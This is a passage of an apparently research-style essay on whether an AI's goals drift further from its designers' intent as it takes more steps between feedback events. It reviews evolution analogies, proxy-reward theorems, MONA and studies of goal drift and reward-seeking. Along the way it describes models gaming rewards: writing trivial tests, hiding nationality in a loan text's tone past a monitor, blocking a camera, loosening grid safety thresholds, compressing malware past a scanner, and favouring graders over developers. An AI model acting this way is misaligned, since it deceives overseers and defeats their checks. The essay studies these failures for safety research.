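| Unripe apples among those picked, cold orchard | 10% | 30% |
| Picks the unripe apple when colour and ripeness conflict | 99% | 5% |

The colour robot does better in both orchards, although it ignores ripeness. The squeezing robot fails in the cold because it lacks skill, not because it has a different goal. In a warm orchard with the same apples, its error rate would still be 5% and it would beat the colour robot, so a score under new conditions also depends on which conditions changed. Only the choice test separates goals from skill, but a researcher has to suspect a particular proxy before setting up the test.

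### The argument in four premises

One way to turn the 2024 commenter's hunch about horizons into an argument is:

1. The outer process corrects the system only at feedback events.
2. Between those events, the inner process pursues a signal of its own, which only approximates the target.
3. The more serial steps the inner process takes, the more situations it finds in which the signal and the target come apart.
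4. Each feedback event can correct only a limited amount.

The conclusion is that goal divergence grows with the number of serial steps per feedback event.

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that each step adds an amount a to the gap, that n steps pass between feedback events, and that each event removes a fraction c of the gap. Let G be the size of the gap just before an event, once it has settled down. The event leaves (1 − c)G, and the next n steps add an, so

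G = (1 − c)G + an, which gives G = an/c

If a and c stay the same, ten times as many steps produce ten times the gap. The conclusion fails if steps do not add to the gap, or if c rises in proportion to n.

### What happens between corrections

Some correction happens between feedback events. Pain makes a child pull its hand off a hot stove within a second, decades before selection could act on the child's genes. Developers can likewise run a monitor that stops an agent halfway through a task. But pain is itself a proxy that selection produced, and a monitor that only stops the agent limits the damage without changing what the agent pursues. If a person reviews the agent's work every thousand steps and retrains it on what they find, each review is a feedback event, and the horizon is a thousand steps. The first premise still holds in these cases, but they show that it is easy to overestimate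 how long a system runs uncorrected.

The second premise fits a brain better than a language model. A person feels hunger, pleasure and pain throughout the decades between one generation and the next, whereas a model receives no reward while it writes. The model may still act as though it were pursuing a goal acquired in training, but researchers would have to test for that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a system with frozen parameters does not explicitly optimize an objective when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. They leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

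Even a learner with its own reward signal doesn't necessarily pursue that signal. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives the example of a person who doesn't want to take cocaine, although the drug acts strongly on the brain's reward system. Past rewards shape what a person wants, but the person may want a career or a happy family rather than the reward itself.

### Whether more steps find more gaps

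Suppose each step of thought has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up a way to satisfy the signal without serving the target. The chance of finding at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n

The probability is 3% for an attempt of 30,000 tokens and 63% for one of a million. For the 1.26 billion brain updates in Pope's human generation, it is practically 100%. But the formula treats every step as an independent try, and real thinking is often repetitive, as when a model checks the same sum ten times without exploring anything new.

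The quality of the search matters as well as its length. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A highly capable agent could therefore loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get any of them accepted, let alone cause a blackout. In this example, the danger comes from the agent's ability to understand and control its surroundings. A fast, capable planner might find the loophole in fewer steps than a poor one would spend on harmless changes.

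A more basic objection is that reasoning can leave goals unchanged. Someone who spends a week on a tax return takes an enormous number of mental steps and wants much the same things afterwards. If the colour robot spent ten times as long planning, it might find more unripe red apples, or even a pot of red paint, and score worse on the true target. But it would choose the red apple in the conflict test however long it planned. The third premise is therefore more plausible if divergence means a worse score on the target than if it means a change in what the system pursues.

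Extra steps can also narrow the gap. Suppose a robot's goal is to pick ripe apples, and it uses colour only as a quick guide. With more time, it can also check firmness and leave a hard red apple on the tree. Longer reasoning generally helps a system achieve more of its goal, so whether the target benefits depends on what that goal is.

Inner updates are different because they change the learner. A person who starts gambling to spend time with friends may, after a few hundred evenings, gamble for its own sake. Learning has changed the goal, which a longer calculation with fixed parameters could not do in the same way. The premise is therefore strongest for evolution and weakest for an ordinary language model, which makes no inner updates during an attempt. A long chain of thought could still change the goal the model follows in that attempt, for instance if its reasoning leads it to reinterpret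 its instructions, but the change would not normally outlast the context.

### How much one correction can achieve

How much a feedback event can correct a goal depends on how well it distinguishes the target from a proxy. If every ripe apple in the training orchard is red, a million correct verdicts give no evidence on whether the robot should look for redness or ripeness, but a verdict on one ripe green apple would. A count of feedback events, or even of the bits they could carry, is therefore no substitute for knowing how often the proxy and the target conflict in training.

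The amount of correction can also grow with the interval. Burke's mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when the rewards were ten times as far apart. If feedback worked that way on goals, c would be proportional to n. Writing c = bn gives

G = an/(bn) = a/b

so the number of steps drops out. The mice were learning that a tone predicts sugar water, and nobody was correcting their goals. Still, their behaviour is a counterexample to the assumption that a learner must take the same amount from every feedback event.

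Marklund and colleagues offer the most precise version of the fourth premise. They imagine a designer who gives an agent a fixed proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then becomes capable enough to find the best way to maximize that reward. For the expected result to stay above a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

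bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here 1 is the best possible result, and q is a small number that reflects how well things would turn out if the agent maximized an arbitrary reward. The remaining symbol, p, concerns how easily the agent can bring about a particular outcome. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest of these chances is p.

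With V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the total is about 4 million bits. The 66,000 preference comparisons in DeepSeek-R1's training could supply at most a sixtieth of that. These values are only illustrative, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent could require far more bits. One outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, because any one of them may be unattainable.

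The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. An extended version allows the agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People and neural networks generalize far more flexibly, so a few well-chosen judgements may teach them more about what is valuable than the theorem allows. Models also learn about human values from their pretraining text.

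The bound applies to a reward that never changes. Marklund and colleagues expect that a designer could do better by updating the reward while the agent works, but leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. They also prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy reward leads to a better expected result than uninformed behaviour, as long as a mild condition holds and the agent optimizes the reward only weakly.

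### When updating a proxy prevents the damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an earlier model that shows how the timing of updates can matter. In the model, a person can change the world only through a robot. The person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that objective as far as possible.

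Their example is a service that recommends videos. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. The service optimizes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each and the other two at 7, and that nothing can fall below zero:

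| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way, while overall utility first improves and then falls below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. But utility ends below any chosen level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, for every level of utility.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for the chosen level. The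 result holds for every fixed proxy that omits an attribute, whatever method the robot uses to optimize it.

A person who can update the proxy may avoid this. The key quantity is an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from increasing it slightly divided by the extra resources this takes. In the video example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers chose the right attributes to start with. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal. This is the best point in the table, so the designers should stop the robot there.

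Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made from the most sensitive attributes is certain to improve matters within some distance of the current state. Besides diminishing returns, the proof requires the robot to be efficient, which means that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only where this helps the proxy. If the robot changes the world at a speed of less than ε and the person updates the proxy after every interval δ, the robot travels less than

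ε × δ

between updates. As long as that distance stays within the safe range, each round makes the person better off.

This is the best theoretical support for counting steps instead of calendar time. A robot that works twice as fast needs updates twice as often, because the safe limit is on how far it moves between updates. If every step has a maximum size, limiting the number of steps also limits the distance. But only steps that change the world count towards that distance. A robot can think for a million steps without travelling any distance, though it may then choose a more damaging direction.

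The result depends heavily on what the person knows and how the robot behaves. The person has to see the current state of the world and know which attributes matter most in it. If the robot can be wasteful, even frequent updates don't guarantee safety, because it could destroy most of the community's well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the next update, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. By contrast, a robot that keeps all the omitted attributes constant can run indefinitely without harm if the proxy correctly values the remaining ones. In both cases, the rules for what the robot may change matter more than the interval between updates.

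### Why selection would install intermediate goals

In the robot model, a person gives the robot an incomplete objective because nobody can write down a complete one. No one writes an objective for evolution, but several theories explain why it would also produce creatures whose goals are proxies for fitness.

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argues that genes act too slowly to direct an animal's behaviour from moment to moment. Genes act by controlling which proteins a body makes, and building an embryo this way takes weeks or months, while behaviour has to respond within seconds or fractions of a second. Genes therefore influence behaviour by building a nervous system in advance, much as a programmer prepares a chess computer and then leaves it to play.

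With innate rewards, genes don't have to specify a rule for every situation. Dawkins points out that a liking for sweet tastes contains a prediction that eating sugar will help the animal's genes survive. The prediction fails for saccharin, and in a world with far too much sugar.

This comes close to an argument from serial steps. The more decisions an animal makes between rounds of selection, the fewer of them selection can fix in advance and the more it has to leave to the brain. But the speed difference explains only why proxies exist, not how far they will depart from fitness. Dawkins suggests that the trend could end with a single instruction to do whatever the brain thinks best for the survival of its genes, though no species has reached that point. If brains became that capable, more delegation would bring goals closer to what selection favours.

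Economists have studied a related question by treating evolution as a designer that chooses an animal's utility function, the ranking that guides its choices. Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that a utility function is an efficient way to deal with novelty, because no genome could list the right response to every possible gamble. A simpler solution is to attach a value to results such as a full stomach and let the animal learn which options produce them.

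Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why value is not attached to offspring directly. If individuals understood perfectly how their choices affect their reproduction, selection could simply make them want descendants. But they know only their present circumstances, while selection has in effect accumulated information about what usually helped past generations. It is therefore better for them to value food or status for its own sake. The theory can also account for preferences that look irrational. In its leading example, people's enjoyment often depends on tempting options they did not choose, as when a salad is less satisfying with a cake on the table.

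Other models explain why satisfaction fades. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) compare happiness to a measuring instrument that has a limited range and cannot register tiny differences. The instrument is most useful when its range is centred on the options available now, so people's happiness adjusts to what they and their neighbours already have. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. Someone might work for years to buy a bigger house and soon get used to it. Fully anticipating such adjustments would distort people's incentives to plan ahead, and the overestimate reduces this distortion.

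In these models, the creature's goals differ from fitness even when selection works as well as possible. The difference depends mainly on how much the individual knows, and more learning within a lifetime could improve that knowledge and so reduce the need for proxies. The models do not imply that a billion learning steps produce more divergence than a million.

Skill at pursuing goals is no evidence that the goals match the target. In a survey of the field, Robson (2001) defines rationality as how well an individual maximizes utility while using all the available information, so a person could be perfectly rational in this sense and leave no descendants.

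### Short-horizon approval

Developers do not have to leave an AI's incentives as they find them. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. This is how an agent learns to plan, but also how it learns to prepare an exploit in one step and profit from it in a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that connection. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent at step t maximizes only

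r_t + A_t

where r_t is the immediate reward and A_t is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on a Gemini model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

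In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications to confirm this, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. This is a choice test like the one with the apples, and it revealed a problem the monitor had missed.

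Both tasks had two steps per episode, and the two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in how they assigned credit. Only one model learned to cheat, and counting reasoning steps per feedback event would not have predicted that difference.

A longer horizon did increase cheating in a third task, but this was the horizon over which the agent optimized its rewards. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box, which let it score with both. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it still performed well without cheating over a range of horizons.

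Short-horizon training loses its protection if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the approval score came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job, and the model being trained learned to get information about nationality past the monitor by influencing that copy. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that returns the expected answers one by one. A step can be a whole turn of dialogue, so a very long chain of thought might count as one. Length therefore matters in practice, and Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

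The quality of the overseer also limits what the method can achieve. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the data released with the original camera experiment and adds a pilot in which a trained classifier replaces the perfect overseer:

| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
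| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last agent never cheated but usually failed at the task, so it would rank very differently on cheating than on success. It had only 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, and the pilot cannot show whether more training would bring the cheating back.

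### The case for reward structure

Frequent feedback can even increase divergence if it rewards the wrong thing. Every reward the colour robot gets for a red apple strengthens its reliance on colour. In the formula for the gap, c is then negative, so each feedback event widens the gap. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. In their example, an agent has learned to make money by emailing malicious software. If a scanner checks its outgoing code and training penalizes whatever the scanner catches, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Running the scanner more often would just make the agent learn this faster.

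A model's existing tendencies can also outweigh the feedback it gets in training. In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so the model got more reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think this happened because the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began.

Byrnes emphasizes the design of the rewards and the new options a learner can create. To make the comparison with AI closer, Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, including an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, finds that everything works well, and leaves them alone. When she returns in 2025, people still have the same drives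 but have transformed the world in which those drives operate. They eat ice cream, explore video games instead of the countryside, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

In Byrnes's account, this transformation requires people to generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and keep building on the results. Each round can create options that the designer never considered. This supports the third premise only for steps that accumulate into new knowledge and technology, which can open new gaps. A billion steps that each animal repeats from scratch, as chimpanzees largely do, need not have that effect.

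Byrnes also takes seriously the objection that Ev was absent for 100,000 years, while developers can supervise an AI as it works. If people review each new idea before the AI builds on it, they can give feedback on new options as they arise. Byrnes doubts that they will keep up. In terms of the four premises, the disagreement is about whether feedback events will keep pace with the learner's discoveries.

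Differences between human drives are evidence that structure matters. The taste for sugar and the desire for friendship operate in the same brains, over the same lifetimes and between the same rounds of selection, so the number of steps per generation can't distinguish them. Yet food companies easily satisfy the first with products that harm people's health, while according to Byrnes most people's deepest values still centre on other people. Byrnes thinks this is because technology has so far been poor at exploiting social instincts, and worries that AI companions with expressive faces and voices could change that.

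## Experiments that bear on the prediction

Human history contains no pair of learners that differ almost only in the number of steps between feedback events. Simulations of evolution could provide one, because the experimenter controls both the outer and inner processes.

### Rewards shaped by an outer loop

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman put simulated creatures into a grid world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good its current situation was and stayed the same for life. The other chose its moves and was adjusted at every time step. If the rating had just gone up, the creature became more likely to repeat its last move. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced.

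The ratings served as the creature's goals. Only selection could change them, while the creature's behaviour changed throughout its life. Populations that both evolved and learned tended to survive longest, and evolution without learning did poorly. Ackley and Littman also describe an effect called shielding. A creature born with a strong tendency to flee from carnivores can survive even if its first network rates carnivores as good. Selection then does little to correct the rating, so the goal can go wrong whether the creature's life is long or short. The experiment compared only no inner updates with many, which also changed how well the creatures could adapt, and it did not compare longer lives with shorter ones.

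Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward evolution ought to give an animal. They defined the best reward as

r* = argmax_r E[F(h_r)]

where h_r is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r, F is the fitness of that history and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. In one test, the agent lived in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the time steps when the agent was not hungry, but it could not eat while it was thirsty. The best reward turned out to depend on thirst as well as hunger. Agents with this reward achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded for fitness alone, because they did not have to discover by luck that drinking makes eating possible.

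The thirsty agent might look misaligned in a choice test between water and food, even though its reward raises its fitness. As in Samuelson and Swinkels's theory, this proxy reward helps only because the agent's knowledge is limited. More learning steps per life could therefore reduce the need for it, contrary to the prediction. But the experiment compared rewards and did not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

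In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2020) used gradient training for the outer loop. Over a life of many episodes, an agent learned from an internal reward that a second network produced. The outer loop adjusted this second network to increase the total real reward over the agent's life. The resulting internal rewards encouraged the agent to explore unfamiliar places. In a task where two objects swapped values partway through life, they also helped it abandon its old habit.

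In one comparison, the outer loop optimized the internal reward to maximize real reward over a single episode instead of a whole lifetime, and the resulting internal reward was worse at encouraging exploration. This shortened the outer loop's horizon without changing how the agent learned. The researchers measured how much real reward the agents earned, so we can't tell from these results how often an agent would choose the internal reward over the real one.

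### When the outer loop sees only a few steps

Yuhuai Wu, Mengye Ren and colleagues studied inner updates per feedback event directly in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). Their outer loop chose a network's learning rate and scored each choice by the network's loss after a limited number of training steps. A high learning rate adds noise almost at once, but the improvements it speeds up take time to accumulate.

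Suppose a high rate adds 0.1 to the loss through noise and removes 1% of the remaining error at each step. A low rate adds only 0.01 but removes 0.1% per step. If the error starts at 1, the losses are:

| Steps before the judgement | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.005 | 1.051 |
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | 0.378 | 0.100 |

An outer loop that evaluates learning rates after five steps selects the low rate, although after 1,000 steps the high rate's loss is about a quarter of the low rate's. In experiments on standard datasets, Wu and colleagues found that even a horizon of 100 steps led to learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

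In this experiment, the outcome moved further from the aim when the outer loop allowed fewer inner updates before evaluating the result, because early loss is a poor proxy for final loss. This is evidence about proxies in general more than about goals, since a network doesn't pursue a learning rate. The experiment also doesn't control for computation, since each evaluation requires more computation when the horizon is longer.

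### Refreshing the reward between rounds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) is the classic demonstration in language models that a proxy's score can rise while its target's score falls. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. When they then trained a language model to score well on a proxy, the proxy's score almost always rose, while the gold score rose at first and often fell afterwards.

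Gao and colleagues also tried a method that involves no training. The language model writes n answers, and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score roughly followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

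This curve is hard to reconcile with a serial scale, because the gold score can fall as n increases even though the numbers of reasoning steps and inner updates do not grow. The model can write all n answers in parallel, and its parameters never change. In the version with training, more updates against the same proxy eventually increased divergence, which fits a count of inner updates if a feedback event means a new set of gold judgements. But the researchers did not refresh the proxy or vary the length of the answers independently.

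*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effect of refreshing the proxy reward model during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, a gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a proxy was trained on the comparisons, and a language model with 410 million parameters was trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

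In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at such distances. The gap between the proxy's scores and the gold scores narrowed, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained.

The proxy did best when it learned from the comparisons from all rounds so far, so part of the benefit came from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. However, refreshing the proxy also helped when it learned only from the latest 1,000, which covered answers from the previous round's model. That model had already learned to exploit an earlier proxy. Feedback can therefore correct more with the same number of bits when it concerns what the model has started to do.

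Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable method. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the language model could not recover from its earlier over-optimization, even with a better proxy, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

Wolf and colleagues kept the interval at 6,000 steps, and the total number of comparisons grew with each refresh. We can't tell from this whether ten times as many refreshes, each with a tenth of the comparisons, would have worked better.

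### Whether longer reasoning produces consistent errors

A low score after a long attempt might mean that the model consistently pursued the wrong goal, or just that it behaved erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities with the formula

error = bias² + variance

If a model picks the same wrong answer to a question 30 times, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers change from one try to the next, part of the error is variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

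The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors were again less consistent in attempts with more reasoning than the median, although accuracy was about the same.

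Reasoning length varied naturally in these comparisons, and longer reasoning went with more incoherence. The length may be a symptom of confusion, because a model that is already confused may write more. When the researchers assigned larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Bias can also grow while variance's share of the error rises. For example, if bias rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and variance from 0.05 to 0.18, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the consistent part of the error has grown by a fifth.

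Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The networks' errors became more incoherent over more steps. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

All these tasks had clear targets, and the researchers believe that their rewards were not meaningfully misspecified. They warn that if a reward is wrong, more capable models' errors could come mainly from pursuing it consistently. The study is evidence against the idea that long reasoning by itself tends to produce a stable wrong goal. It does not test what happens when training has rewarded a proxy. It also varied the length of reasoning only in finished models and did not vary the feedback interval in training.

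### Goal drift over long contexts

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models kept to a goal they were given. The models managed a simulated share portfolio. For example, their instructions could tell them to minimize carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. Each share served one goal or the other. The profit phase lasted for up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The model then had to detect that the phase was over and return to the original goal, and the researchers scored its next ten steps.

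All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs and drifted only slightly, failing to sell some of its old shares in the hardest conditions.

The researchers then tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. In a second test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings. Drift grew with the number of these replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

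These tests also help separate the effects of context from those of serial computation. In both, the model read the substituted text in parallel, so it did no serial reasoning in place of the missing phase. If drift depended on serial reasoning, it should have been low in both tests, but it was low only when the text contained no examples of the model behaving badly.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

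drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

where S is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that work against it and T is the total budget. With 80% in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.2. In a 30-step test in which news and messages pressed the agents to abandon profit for lower emissions, the newer models showed practically no drift, while GPT-4o mini did drift.

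The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally continued the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. When the inherited record included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

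The newer models had taken no steps of their own before the handover, so a count of their serial steps would have predicted no drift at that point. Yet some models continued the weaker model's mistakes. Drift was greater after the 32-step detour than after a 16-step one, but the longer record also contained more examples to copy. Inherited records had a very different effect in a second setting, where models decided which emergency patients to see first, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

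In both studies, the model receives its goals in its instructions. It gets no reward during the run and its parameters do not change, so the experiments measure how well a goal persists between feedback events. They do not measure how repeated training on long attempts would change the goals a model brings to every task.

### Later training and the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examined changes that training itself produces. They tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. They took versions of o3 from several stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each.

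One copy learned from invented articles and textbooks that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then set both copies programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Because the grader and the authority always favor opposite choices, a positive gap can't come merely from exposure to a lot of text about comprehensions.

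The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, but it stayed small when neither of the conflicting authorities was the grader. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training changed the gap much less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had learned this behavior more weakly.

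The o3 result is evidence against the assumption that feedback events mainly pull a model back towards its intended goal. Later versions had received more feedback, and they more often favoured the grader over the developers when the two conflicted. In the terms of the 2024 exchange, the gap between what the model pursued and what its training rewarded may have shrunk while the gap between its goals and its designers' intentions grew. But the study varied the total amount of reinforcement learning, not the number of steps between scores, and the attempts may have become longer or more varied during the run.

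*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature of training matters, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always produce this tendency.

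### Variety as a rival predictor

Reward-seeking might result from the variety of training environments rather than the length of attempts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to work out what the grader rewards. In a toy model from the post *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

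A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model trains on K kinds of task for a total of T updates, divided equally. For each kind there is a special trick that works, and there is also a general strategy that works everywhere. An update on one kind of task strengthens the general strategy and that task's trick equally. Updates on the other kinds strengthen only the general strategy. If each of those multiplies its odds by e^s, the ratio between the general strategy and any one trick becomes

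starting ratio × e^(sT(1 − 1/K))

Take a starting ratio of 1 to 1,000, T = 1,000 and s = 0.01. With one kind of task, the ratio never changes. With two, it reaches about 0.15, and with ten it reaches 8, so the general strategy wins. The attempts can be equally long in all three cases. (The figures are illustrative, and real skills also carry over from one task to another.)

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If each attempt's traits stay fixed and training only makes some attempts more common than others, the average of a trait changes by

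Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

where z is the amount of the trait in an attempt, w is how strongly training favours that attempt and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of all attempts contain a polite opening, and training gives those attempts a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of polite openings rises from 50% to 60%, whether or not politeness helped to solve the problem.

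The study trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later became stronger or weaker, though the size and course of the change differed between features. The equation has no separate term for the length of an attempt, so length can matter only by changing which traits correlate with reward or by adding steps that alter the traits.

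Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also focus on the content of training. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features were one driver of their behaviour there. A conspicuous feature such as an apple's colour might therefore become a goal regardless of how many steps separate the rewards.

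### An experiment that would separate the measures

None of these studies varied the length of a training attempt while holding total feedback fixed and then tested for a proxy goal. *Elastic Horizon* did vary the length of attempts, but it measured how many tasks the agents completed. A new experiment could reuse the apples in a text game. A small language model is given each apple's colour immediately and can query its firmness. In training, colour indicates ripeness correctly 95% of the time. A program with a record of which apples are ripe marks some of the model's attempts right or wrong. A reward model trained on these marks scores all the attempts.

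Every run has 2,000 updates of 64 attempts each, and 16,000 verdicts, which carry at most 16,000 bits. The first 4,000 verdicts train the initial reward model. From update 500 onwards, the other 12,000 arrive either 400 at a time, every 50 updates, or 4,000 at a time, every 500 updates. Attempts contain either 1,000 or 10,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, counting only the time to write the attempts, the four combinations are:

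| Attempts and refreshes | Tokens per attempt | Updates per refresh | Serial tokens per refresh | Time per refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
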